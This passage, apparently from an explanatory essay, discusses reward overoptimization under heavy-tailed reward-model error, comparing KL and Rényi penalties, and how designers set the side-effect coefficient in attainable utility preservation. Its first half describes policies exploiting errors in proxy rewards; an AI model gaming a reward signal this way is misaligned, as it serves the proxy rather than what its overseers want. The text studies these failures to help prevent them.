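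They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. A search for token sequences with very high rewards also found nothing dangerous. Using its best sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. They couldn't search all possible sequences, so heavier tails may exist.

Light-tailed error does not rule out overoptimization either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero if error and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. They believe that real errors are not independent of quality, which would explain why overoptimization occurs even with reward models that appear light-tailed.

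Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond by replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which punishes large probability ratios more:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it is log(1 + χ²). Zhang and colleagues prove that any fixed Rényi budget keeps the gain in proxy reward finite if the tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^a) for some a > 0. The power law in the table has heavier tails than that, but its variance is finite, so a budget of ε at α = 2 limits the gain to σ₀√(e^ε − 1), where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the baseline's rewards. This works because the α = 2 divergence, shown in the last column,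 rises as the policy relies on rarer rewards, while KL falls.

They tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Since common reward models appear light-tailed, they created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With a KL penalty, the relation between reward and divergence was unstable, and a higher proxy reward did not reliably correspond to a higher score from a stronger reward model. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave smoother curves.

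The experiment used the same β of 1 for every Rényi order α from 1 to 10. Rényi divergence never falls as α rises, so a higher order penalizes the same policy at least as much. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength.

### How do designers set the coefficient for side effects?

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the reward for attainable utility preservation as

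$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

where Penalty is the total change in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. Scale is usually its total ability to pursue them if it does nothing. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with episodes of up to 20 steps, such as one where the agent has to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner. Their default λ was 0.67. For relative reachability they used 0.2, to match earlier results.

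They also varied λ. In the crate world, the agent began to cause side effects when λ was small. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal in any of the worlds, because of how the penalty is scaled. Reaching the goal earns 1 point but ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, which leaves 1 − λ points.

The threshold is 1 only because the goal is worth 1 point. If the goal were worth 10 points, the threshold would be 10. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), notes that multiplying λ by the same constant can offset a rescaling of the reward.

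Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent acts effectively. They loosely describe λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward might be, which makes it a measure of distrust rather than the weight on a known harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) criticizes the original method for offering no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target, and adjusts λ during use until bad outcomes occur at a chosen rate.

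Turner and colleagues avoid constrained MDPs because designers may be unable to specify all the relevant constraints. That is a good objection to setting a separate limit for every vase and socket, but their penalty already combines all changes into a single number, which a designer could cap. The cap is hard to choose. A cap of 0.5 might seem reasonable to a designer who didn't know that finishing the task uses a whole unit of scaled penalty, but an agent with that budget could finish in at most half its runs.

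If the designer knows how well the agent has to perform, a third option is to fix the reward and minimize the cost. In the square-root example with an unknown θ, suppose the agent must earn 20 points. The minimum cost is then 4/θ². If θ is 2 rather than 1, the cost falls from 4 to 1, whereas a fixed budget would keep it at 4 and a fixed coefficient would raise it to 16. But if θ is 0.5, the cost rises to 16, so this option suits tasks where the required performance matters more than the side effects.
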